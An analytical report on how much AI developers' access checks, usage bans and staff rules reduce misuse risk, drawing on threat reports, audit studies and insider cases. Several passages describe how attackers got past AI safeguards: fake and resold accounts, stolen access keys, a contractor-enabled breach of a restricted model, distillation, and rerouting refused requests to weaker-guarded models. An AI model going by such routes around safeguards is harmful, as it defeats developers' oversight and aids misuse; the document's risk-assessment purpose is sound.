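The figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against China. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the September findings, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI has reported similar evasion, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

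A scheme like Daybreak would not necessarily fail in the same way. Most of these accounts were for generally available models, and Anthropic describes asking users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse. Requiring a new identity and a new physical key for each account would make 24,000 accounts far more expensive.

Friction at sign-up would make a single account only slightly more expensive, and some attackers need only one. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The hypothetical biological attack in the uplift model needed 120 harmful requests, which would easily fit in one account. Sign-up friction therefore works best against abuse that needs a very large number of requests, which is rarely the kind people fear could cause mass casualties.

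Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models and no malicious cyber operations on them. It also found no malicious cyber operations on Fable, which is open to the public and has strong technical safeguards. Mythos's record therefore isn't good evidence for vetting unless somebody can separate the effect of restricted access from that of the safeguards. Attackers may also have ignored Mythos because the public models were good enough for them, or used it without Anthropic noticing.

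### Stolen keys, resellers and a leaked model

An attacker can get around even a careful access check by using someone else's account. Anthropic investigated criminals whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI access keys from the companies they broke into and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

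OpenAI's physical security key helps protect a person's login if their password is stolen, since a thief would need the key as well. Programs use separate access keys, and limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses should make a stolen access key less useful. An estimate of account theft should consider these measures, but they don't help a reviewer recognise an impostor.

Resellers let people who lack the skill to get around a check pay someone who has it. One reseller account that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer used Opus 5, then among Anthropic's stronger models, to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Another operator ran a platform for dozens of life scientists in regions that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026,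 but the operator was back within days and, within weeks, was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

If amateurs can buy access from professionals, their chance of getting in depends on the professionals' ability and on the price, which weakens the common assumption that it depends on their own skill.

In the clearest breach of a restricted model, members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without using a fake customer. *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* reports that they gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had been using it for about two weeks when Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group still had access when the news came out.

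According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the public learned of the breach from a person with knowledge of the group, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The person also said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity work. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed its investigation a day after Bloomberg's story and had found no breach beyond the supplier's environment. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before the journalists did.

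Lindner thought that a leak "was bound to happen", and simple arithmetic supports him. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, on purpose or by accident, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10 percent with 100 people and 86 percent with 2,000. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but the chance of a leak does rise with the number of people who have access, however honest the approved companies are.

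He also inferred that China must already have the model. That goes too far, since a breach by hobbyists doesn't show who else found the opening. One incident also doesn't show how often such breaches happen. For a risk estimate, it mainly shows that the refusal rate for applicants leaves out suppliers and their staff. A leak to a handful of people also adds far less to total exposure than a leak to anyone who wants access, so the analyst has to estimate a leak's size as well as its probability.

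### Audit studies from other fields

In an audit study, researchers pose as customers and record how sellers respond. They know how many applications they sent, so they can calculate a pass rate.

The best-known study of identity checks is *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, who first published their results in 2012. International rules require firms that set up companies to collect proof of a customer's identity, because criminals use anonymous shell companies to hide money. The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in about 180 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. They randomly varied the emails so that some customers looked ordinary and others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing.

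In 48 percent of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties.

The firms did react to some warning signs. They replied less often to customers with apparent links to terrorism and offered them anonymous companies less often. They also replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but the firms that replied were less likely to demand certified documents. A check can therefore work better against one kind of dangerous customer than another, even when the same firms carry it out.

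Neither percentage should be used in a risk estimate as the failure rate of an AI developer's check. The study measured whether firms asked for proof, which OpenAI always requires from individual applicants. It didn't measure how often a false document would have worked. The percentages also leave out firms that never replied, even though getting no reply keeps an applicant out just as a refusal does.

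The study applies better to a market in which many companies sell access to the same model. If 22 percent of sellers ask for nothing, the chance that at least one of ten sellers picked at random asks for nothing is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92 percent. A developer that vets its own customers carefully but also sells through cloud platforms and resellers therefore has to audit those sellers too.

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer match for AI in biology, since they may have to judge both the order and the customer. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, in a test of this screening, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The result reflects the screening of orders as well as customers, so it isn't a failure rate for identity checks alone. The two suppliers that didn't ship would have deserved credit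 for their own checks, but those checks would hardly have hindered a buyer who could order from the other 36.

A provider that hosts a model can keep monitoring customers after approving them, whereas a DNA supplier can't see how its product is used after delivery. The provider loses that advantage if a customer's contract prevents it from keeping records. Some of the biology users in Anthropic's cases reached Claude through services that retained no data.

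### Why one pass rate is not enough

An overall refusal rate can look excellent while the check misses most of the risk. Suppose 1,000 malicious people apply, and those whom the check refuses find no other way to get help from AI:

| Applicants | Number | Share of potential harm | Refused | Share of all harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 950 | 10% | 99% | 9.9% |
| Organised groups | 50 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
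| All | 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 28% |

The developer could truthfully report that it refuses 95 percent of malicious applicants. An analyst who therefore credited the access checks with a 95 percent reduction in risk would overstate their benefit more than threefold.

Whether real harm is this concentrated depends on the threat. It isn't in the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, where the two lowest actor tiers account for about 73 percent of the AI-enabled harm under public access because phishing and fraud are so common. A check that stopped everyone in those tiers and nobody else would warrant a large credit. But it would still leave more than USD 18 billion of harm a year, well above the USD 1 billion benchmark, because organised criminals would be unaffected.

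A very small number of people could account for nearly all the expected harm from a biological attack. In that case, an analyst can learn almost nothing about the risk from how access checks affect the average applicant. A novice acting alone might give up when asked for identification, but a state laboratory can supply real documents.

The field evidence fits this division but mostly covers one side of it. It shows that well-funded companies, organised criminals and suspected state-linked operators can get accounts. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they reveal little about ordinary offenders, and they include nobody who gave up at the sign-up page. It is reasonable to believe that checks stop many opportunists, because passing a check takes effort and opportunists have little at stake. But this is an inference from incentives that nobody has measured, and resellers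 could make it less true.

A developer should therefore report separate pass rates for each actor tier and for each route to access: applying under a false identity, using a stolen or shared account, buying from a reseller, and getting in through a supplier. Test applications measure only the first route.

### One developer's risk and everybody's risk

There is direct evidence that some attackers turn to another model when a check keeps them out. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The platform for life scientists automatically sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

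The substitute isn't always as good. Anthropic's filters confined a researcher working on avian influenza to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weaker models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, but Anthropic judges that their help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. Technical safeguards caused the switch in all three cases, but someone who fails an identity check has the same options.

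A developer can therefore cut its own contribution to risk without cutting total risk by as much. If the check keeps out attackers who account for a share *e* of the uplift, the two credits are:

Credit for the developer's own contribution = uplift × e

Credit for total risk = uplift × e × (1 − s × h)

Here *s* is the share of excluded attackers who switch to another model, and *h* is how much that model helps them, as a fraction of the help they lost. With the earlier invented uplift of USD 60 million and a check that excludes 80 percent of it, the results are:

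| What excluded attackers do | Fall in the developer's contribution | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to working without AI | USD 48m | USD 48m |
| Half switch to a model that helps 75 percent as much | USD 48m | USD 30m |
| All switch to that model | USD 48m | USD 12m |
| All switch to an equally good model | USD 48m | none |

A developer or a court may want to know how much harm passes through one company's product, but a regulator concerned with how many people will get hurt needs to know how much total harm falls. Developers have an incentive to quote the larger of the two figures.

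Access controls also deserve less credit for reducing total risk as other models improve, especially open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, speeds up this improvement. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as close to some of the most advanced models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that its development involved unauthorised use of Claude. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges hardly touch those subjects, and that it doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. If account controls fail to prevent distillation, the resulting model can give people who are refused access an alternative, and the same controls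 then do less to reduce total risk.

Klein thinks stopping fraudulent access completely is very hard, but slowing it down is worth the effort. Slowing it down keeps *h* in the formula low for longer.

Developers acknowledge that they depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's framework, in which the company expects society to be effectively protected only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". They also note that OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour by considering marginal risk, the risk its own model adds to what is already available. This is a fair way to measure total risk, but it can give every developer an excuse at once, since each can cite the others' open models as a reason not to restrict its own.

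Suppose two developers offer equally good models to the public, and attackers will use whichever they can get. If one adds a check that keeps out 80 percent of attackers, total harm doesn't change, because everyone it refuses moves to the other. If both add such a check and the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both still has a 36 percent chance of getting past at least one, so the uplift falls by 64 percent, or USD 38.4 million. If the checks fail for exactly the same attackers, it falls by 80 percent, or USD 48 million. A regulator could credit that reduction to a rule that binds both developers, even though neither could claim any of it by acting alone.

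## Whether usage terms and bans deter misuse

Anyone who gets past an access check has also accepted the provider's usage terms. Crediting those terms in a risk estimate means assuming that the terms lead some of these people to attempt less misuse.

Usage terms by themselves can only affect people who know what the terms forbid and care about the consequences. Enforcement can also affect people who never read the terms, because a ban takes away their account. Criminologists call this incapacitation and distinguish it from deterrence, where people hold back because they expect a penalty. In the risk equation, deterrence lowers the number of actors or attempts, while a ban partway through an attempt lowers that attempt's chance of success.

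### What a provider can threaten

In deterrence theory, offenders weigh what they could gain against the punishment they expect. How strongly the threat deters them depends on how certain, quick and severe the punishment is.

Providers are limited mainly in how severely they can punish misuse. They cannot imprison anyone, and an individual who loses an account loses little more than a subscription, although a company that has built its product on the model has much more to lose. The certainty of punishment depends on the provider's monitoring, and deterrence also depends on what users believe about that monitoring.

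A provider can act against misuse faster than a court can, by closing an account the same day. Israeli police arrested two men in September 2016 for running vDOS, a service that sold attacks on websites. The case still appeared to be unresolved in 2019, when *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) reviewed police action against such services.

For someone who misuses AI for profit, how quickly a ban comes can matter more than how certain it is. Suppose a fraudster pays USD 20 for an account and earns USD 500 from it at a steady rate over a week. If the provider bans every such account after a week, the fraudster makes a profit of USD 480 on each one and buys another. If the provider bans them within six hours, each account earns at most about USD 18, less than the fraudster paid for it.

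Punishment can also change how people offend without stopping them, which the sociologist Jack Gibbs called restrictive deterrence. Anthropic found that influence operators used foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and location-masking services to hide. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one scam network removed the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A fall in detected violations after a provider tightens its rules could therefore mean that people are misusing the model less or hiding their misuse better.

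### How enforcement works in practice

In its guidance for companies that build on its models, OpenAI describes a sequence that it introduced with GPT-5:

1. Automated classifiers sort requests by risk.
2. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model.

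A customer's app may have thousands of users, so OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that the customer attach a "safety identifier" to each user's requests, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address. OpenAI can then hold back an answer while it runs more checks, or block that one user. OpenAI's guidance applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

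OpenAI's warning gives an honest customer time to find the user who caused the problem, but a dishonest customer learns from it that OpenAI has noticed and has up to a week to move elsewhere. Blocked users can try again under a new email address. OpenAI asks its customers to stop them from opening new accounts, so whether a ban lasts depends on the customer's own procedure.

### Warnings to computer intruders

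No public experiment has tested whether an AI provider's terms reduce misuse. The closest evidence comes from trials in which researchers showed warnings to people who were doing something forbidden or about to do it.

Three of these trials took place at large American universities. The researchers set up decoy computers, waited for intruders to break in, and randomly assigned some of the computers to display a banner. In two trials, the banner said that the system was monitored and that unauthorised use was prohibited and could lead to criminal penalties. The third used a shorter message about surveillance.

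*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reported two experiments. The first recorded 971 intrusions on 86 computers, 42 of which displayed a warning banner. Intruders who saw the banner were no more likely to leave within five seconds, and they came back just as often. Computers with the banner had about 12 intrusions each, against 10 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Intrusions ended sooner with the banner. For repeat intrusions, this effect was weaker on computers with fast connections, which are probably more valuable to an intruder.

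The other two trials found no effect. In one, with 660 computers, the shorter banner did not stop intruders from entering commands or returning. In the other, with 502 computers, it did not change whether they explored the system or altered file permissions. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, rates the banners "Ineffective".

Shorter intrusions might still do less damage. But Maimon told START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, that the findings don't extend to government and financial networks, because these attract more sophisticated hackers. The intruders also had little reason to think a university could find them. An AI provider's threat is more credible than the university's to a customer who has paid by credit card, but not to someone using a stolen key.

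### Warnings about illegal content

Warnings worked much better in a study of young men who had clicked on an advert for legally doubtful pornography. Researchers in Australia built a fake fitness website with adverts for sites that did not exist. Some visitors who clicked went straight to the fake site's entrance, while others first saw a full-screen warning. The researchers counted how many in each group then tried to enter.

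| Type of warning | People in the comparison | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 199 | 73% | 48% |
| Sharing certain images is a crime, text only | 279 | 60% | 43% |
| The same text with an animated arrest | 351 | 60% | 38% |
| Threat of punishment, or offer of help | 474 | about 75% | 35% to 47% |

The warnings in the table cut attempts to enter by about a quarter to a half. The first two rows come from CrimeSolutions, which rates these warnings "Effective", and the third comes from *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*.

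The last row is from *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024). Messages that offered confidential help also worked, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. An interruption may be enough to make some people reconsider.

These effects are large, but they apply to a single click, and the researchers didn't know whether the men then found similar material elsewhere. The sites were designed to seem close to the legal limit, so the men may also have learned something new from the warning. By contrast, a person who asks a model for help with ransomware already knows that extortion is a crime.

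A much larger experiment suggests that the wording of a threat matters less when users feel anonymous. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, studied a search engine for the dark web, where software hides users' addresses. The engine blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to a self-help programme. For 70 days in 2025, the researchers rotated eight new messages and a neutral one, then compared the results with those from the previous 70 days.

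Clicks on the help link rose from 8.7 to 15.7 percent of warnings, but the researchers detected no change in the rate of banned searches. They estimated that the odds of a search triggering a warning fell by 8 percent, with a margin of error from a 25 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. Messages about arrest did not reduce banned searches any more than the neutral message did.

Warnings may still affect searching, because the earlier period had a warning page too. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also point out that such searches had already fallen by 58 percent between 2017 and 2024, after earlier measures, so there may have been less room for a further fall.

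Some of the more impressive figures on warnings lack a comparison group. On Pornhub in the United Kingdom, 82 percent of the 2.8 million users who triggered a warning did not repeat that kind of search in the same session, but nobody knows how many would have stopped anyway. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports that three in four surveyed searchers who had seen a warning said they "reflected on or changed their behaviour". That figure may include people who reflected but did not stop.

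### Police action against paid attacks

The best evidence that a warning can reduce actual attacks comes from the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for USD 10 to 20 a month, often to young video gamers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts to warn young people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

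Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, because attackers tend to pick victims in their own country. Attacks rose in both countries during 2017, with a trend slope of 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, almost flat. Attacks on British targets began rising again in August, about two months after the campaign ended.

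This was not a randomised trial, so something else that happened only in Britain could explain part of the difference. But the effect is plausible, because the adverts reached people while they were looking for a booter and came from an agency that could arrest them. Usage terms that users accept once at sign-up have neither advantage. A provider could match the timing by showing a warning whenever a classifier flags a request.

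Other police action had shorter effects. Attacks fell for three weeks after a sentencing in the vDOS case, by 24 percent, and after police took down another large booter, Webstresser, by 21 percent. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the seizure of 15 web addresses cut attacks by about a third for ten weeks. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, by security researchers at Cambridge, a round of takedowns in December 2022 reduced attacks by 20 to 40 percent, but the number of attacks recovered in about six weeks. A round in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect.

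A takedown affects all of a booter's customers at once, so it disrupts much more than a single account ban. If even a takedown's effect wears off within weeks, a provider can't claim lasting credit for a wave of bans unless it keeps enforcing its terms.

Private companies can also disrupt this market. Collier and colleagues cite research finding that after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The service probably remained profitable, but many casual customers apparently didn't think an attack was worth the extra trouble.

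### What ban counts leave out

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the previous six months. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or the same people may have repeatedly opened new accounts. The total also includes accounts that did nothing harmful, since Anthropic bans people who sign up from countries it doesn't serve.

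A count of bans doesn't measure what share of misusing accounts a provider catches. If two providers each ban 10,000 accounts for misuse, one that has 12,500 such accounts catches 80 percent of them, while one that has 200,000 catches 5 percent. The count can also rise because bans are failing to deter, since a persistent offender who opens 100 accounts and loses them all adds 100 to it.

Anthropic publishes some information about mistaken bans. Users appealed 398,000 bans in the same six months, and the company overturned 42,000, about one in ten of those appealed. These figures give some indication of how many users were wrongly banned, but they don't measure the misuse that Anthropic missed.

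Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of that period. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The trend therefore can't show whether bans deterred dangerous users.

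Providers learned of some cases only through outside tips. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a scam network in Cambodia. These cases show that a provider's own monitoring doesn't find all misuse.

The threat reports also describe offenders who carried on after a ban. OpenAI removed a Russian operation called Stop News in 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again in 2025, alongside other companies' video tools. Anthropic later exposed an operation by another group that OpenAI had banned. Part of a Chinese network kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

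Disabling a stolen access key stops its use, but a ban can penalize the customer who lost the key instead of the attacker. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political groups using only other people's keys, which mixed the activist's traffic with that of the legitimate owners.

Fraud statistics would not capture the most serious known failure. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada for breaching its usage policy. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, two at home and six at a school, as DW reported. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that staff had reviewed the account but had not seen the credible and imminent planning that would have led them to alert the police. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who return, but the company discovered the killer's second account only after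 the killer's name became public.

### Figures that would support a credit

To estimate how much misuse bans prevent, a provider would need to know what share of misusers it catches, how quickly it catches them and how many return or move to another model. As a rough approximation:

Share of misuse prevented = share of misusers caught × share of their misuse still to come × share who stay away

If a provider bans 40 percent of misusers halfway through what they intended to do, and half of those stay away, the bans prevent 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of the misuse. If it bans the same people a quarter of the way through, the bans prevent 15 percent. The calculation assumes that the people caught are as harmful as those missed, so it may overstate how much harm bans prevent.

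Time to detection is the easiest of these figures to measure, because the provider can find the first violation in its logs. The share of offending accounts caught is harder to measure. A provider could plant test accounts that imitate misuse and count how many its staff find. It could also compare the accounts found by monitoring with those reported by outsiders, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose monitoring finds 400 offending accounts, outside tips identify 50, and 20 are on both lists. Monitoring found 40 percent of the accounts in the tips. If it also found 40 percent of all offending accounts, there are about 1,000 in total. If both methods tend to find the same careless offenders, the total is higher and the share caught is lower.

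OpenAI may already have part of what it needs. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them. That comparison requires some estimate of how often people use ChatGPT to commit scams.

The measured return rate of banned users is always a minimum, because the provider counts only the people it recognises. Investigators at several companies could improve the estimate by comparing evidence about banned users, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in individual cases.

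None of these figures measures deterrence, because they leave out people who never tried to misuse a model. To measure it, a provider could randomly vary the warnings it shows after minor violations and compare how many users try again, on the same account or a new one. It would have to limit the experiment to low-risk requests, because it would be wrong to withhold a safeguard from a suspected bioweapons project for the sake of a comparison.

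### Casual misusers, criminals and mass attackers

Casual misusers are the most likely to respond to a warning. They have little at stake, may not know the legal limits, and can be put off by a small inconvenience. Until the provider has run its own trial, the Australian trials and the British adverts could justify a small provisional credit for warnings that appear at the moment of misuse, but not for text that users scroll past at sign-up. The effect on total risk may still be slight if casual misusers cause little of the harm.

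Criminals who want money are more likely to treat a ban as a business expense. Whether it deters them depends on how much an account earns before the provider closes it and how much the next one costs. A developer could estimate both from its logs and resellers' prices. Without those estimates, the quick recovery of the booter market is a good reason to assume that most profitable operations will continue despite bans.

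Risk estimates should give usage terms and bans no credit for deterring someone who is planning mass harm, because that person already risks life in prison. A warning might even help the attacker by revealing which requests attract attention. A ban could still interrupt the work, and its credit then depends on how long it delays the attacker.

### The indirect value of usage terms

Usage terms can be useful even if they deter nobody, because they give a provider a contractual basis for closing accounts and can reserve the right to inspect conversations and share evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both pass information from their investigations to other companies and to the authorities, who can act against offenders in ways a provider can't.

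Most of the value of usage terms should not be counted as a separate reduction in the likelihood of misuse. If the analyst has already credited bans with a measured effect, that effect includes whatever the terms contributed by making the bans possible. The terms change the estimate mainly when they are inadequate. For example, if a contract prevents the provider from keeping records, the analyst should give less credit for monitoring that customer.

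Referring a user to the police needs a separate estimate from banning them. A referral could stop an attack that a ban would only delay, but only if the provider recognises the danger, reports it in time and the police act. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. To credit the new policy, an analyst would need to know how many dangerous users OpenAI identifies under it and how often the police then intervene. Prosecution usually comes too late to prevent the original harm, but it may stop the same person from offending again, which would lower the risk estimate for later years.

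## Whether staff rules are followed and last

Staff rules should be easier to enforce than usage terms, because the developer knows the people who must follow them. Some risk estimates assume staff rules work almost perfectly. Anterola and colleagues give staff-only use an exposure factor of about zero for all five tiers of attacker, from amateurs to states. They attribute any remaining exposure to insider misuse, outside compromise and theft of the model.

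### What near-zero exposure requires

They estimate that staff-only use would add less than USD 10 million of cyber harm a year, compared with USD 67.9 billion under public access, because very few phishing gangs have a member who works for an AI developer. The average exposure factor is therefore below about 0.00015. It could be 100 times higher before the harm reached their USD 1 billion benchmark, so harm from ordinary cybercrime could stay below the benchmark even if staff broke some rules.

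Theft is a bigger problem for the estimate. If an insider published the model's weights, the exposure factor would rise from about zero to two, and the added harm would rise to USD 135.8 billion a year. The chance of such a leak would have to be below 0.74 percent a year to keep the expected harm below USD 1 billion, and below about one in 13,600 to keep it below USD 10 million. No developer can show from its own record that the chance is this low, because even ten years without a leak would rule out only an annual chance above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

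This calculation assumes that the weights leak at the start of the year and that attackers don't already have an equally good model. A state that stole the weights and kept them secret would add much less harm, because the risk model assumes that AI gives states very little extra help with cyberattacks.

The number of people with "staff-only" access can also vary widely, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them leaks or misuses a model. Anthropic gave about 50,000 contractors access to models without its usual biological filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

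### Errors, shortcuts and deliberate misuse

Staff rules can fail in three ways, and each calls for different evidence:

| Failure | Example | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer leaves a filter off by mistake | Tests of the finished system, records of past errors |
| Routine shortcut | A busy manager approves requests without reading them | Access logs, unannounced checks over many months |
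| Deliberate misuse | An employee copies the weights for a competitor | Attacks by a red team with staff privileges, past insider cases |

A single compliance rate can't be used to estimate the risk from both honest mistakes and deliberate theft. Suppose managers carefully read 90 percent of requests for access to a model's weights. An employee who asks for too much access by mistake has a 10 percent chance of getting it. But if one trusting manager approves all the requests that aren't read carefully, a thief can send a request to that manager and succeed every time.

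Chemical plants' drills and human error rates describe people who are trying to follow the procedure, so they help mainly with honest errors.

### How often people follow workplace rules

Most research on compliance with security rules relies on what employees say they do or intend to do. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) combined many such studies and found that compliance was more closely linked to employees' attitudes and sense of what is normal than to rewards and punishments. This is useful to managers, but it doesn't show how often employees comply.

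Intentions are an imperfect guide to behaviour. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments, mostly outside information security. On average, the experiments strengthened people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed their behaviour by only 0.36. At that ratio, an analyst who assumed that compliance improves as much as the intention to comply would estimate nearly twice the actual improvement.

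Hospitals provide better data because researchers have watched whether staff clean their hands. In *Teaching Hospital Medical Staff to Handwash* (1996), Tibballs reported that doctors in an Australian intensive care unit thought they washed their hands before 73 percent of patient contacts, but observers recorded 9 percent. That was one unit a long time ago, but in a 2010 review of 96 hospital studies, Erasmus and colleagues also found low compliance, with a median rate of 40 percent.

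Observing staff can also raise the compliance rate being measured. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic sensors in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used hand-cleaning dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. An announced audit of an AI developer's staff could overstate compliance in the same way.

Security training has a similarly weak record when researchers measure behaviour. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Training reduced the share who fell for the messages by less than two percentage points. A developer's report that all its staff have completed security training is therefore almost no evidence for lowering a risk estimate.

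None of these percentages should be used as the compliance rate at an AI developer. Nothing stops a nurse from skipping hand-washing, whereas software can block the release of a model's weights until a second person approves. The gap between what people report and what they do also applies there, because employees who break a rule have the most reason to claim they follow it.

AI developers can easily measure some shortcuts because their systems log each request and approval. If a manager has approved 1,000 requests in an average of four seconds and refused none, the second approval is a formality. Developers could also plant requests that contain a visible warning sign, similar to the test applications for access checks, to see how approvers respond. These tests would not show how approvers respond to a thief whose request looks normal.

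### Insiders in nuclear and biological security

Insider attacks are rare enough that most organisations can't calculate a useful failure rate from their own records. Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases from several fields in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances were known. An estimate limited to outsiders would therefore miss the main route to theft, though this finding doesn't show how likely any employee is to steal.

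The best-known biological case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had sent them. Ivins had authorised access to anthrax and often worked alone in the laboratory at night. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the conclusion.

Vetting would have to find a few dangerous people among thousands of harmless ones. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council gave an example of security screening with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A lie detector set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If the employer adjusted it to flag only about 40 innocent people, it would miss eight of the spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the council thought likely in practice.

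Background checks and supervision use different evidence, but both face the problem that offenders are rare. The US government's biosecurity advisory board considered a national reliability programme for people who work with dangerous pathogens, and concluded in 2009 that there was too little evidence it would reduce insider threats to justify the burden. Vetting may still exclude people with an obvious history of violence or fraud, but a developer has no basis for claiming that it removes, say, 90 percent of malicious insiders.

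A two-person rule forces a lone insider to recruit, deceive or avoid a colleague, and it doesn't depend on predicting who is dangerous. If one employee in 1,000 would help a thief, a randomly assigned partner would almost always refuse. But a thief who can choose the partner, or persuade a friend to approve something without looking, faces a much smaller obstacle.

Several checks can also fail together when shortcuts become normal. In August 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Several teams had skipped required checks, and nobody realised for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing from storage. Multiplying the failure rates of those checks as if they were independent would have made such a flight seem practically impossible.

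AI companies have had insider cases too. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about its AI infrastructure. Prosecutors said that Ding copied material into a notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, and that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Ding stole information about chips and software, not a model's weights, but the case shows how an employee with legitimate access can get around monitoring, and how a colleague can help.

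### Published failures at AI developers

Nuclear weapons have elaborate safeguards, so they are an optimistic comparison for AI companies, which change their systems every week. Several AI developers have published enough about their own failures to show how staff rules break down.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, required a review of changes to Grok's standing instructions. In May 2025 Grok began raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that an unauthorised change had caused this and that whoever made it had circumvented the review. In February the company had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the second incident, xAI promised new checks to prevent employees from making changes without review.

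The harm was limited, but a review that one employee can bypass cannot be credited as protection against a malicious insider. Two incidents in three months also suggest that the response to the first was inadequate.

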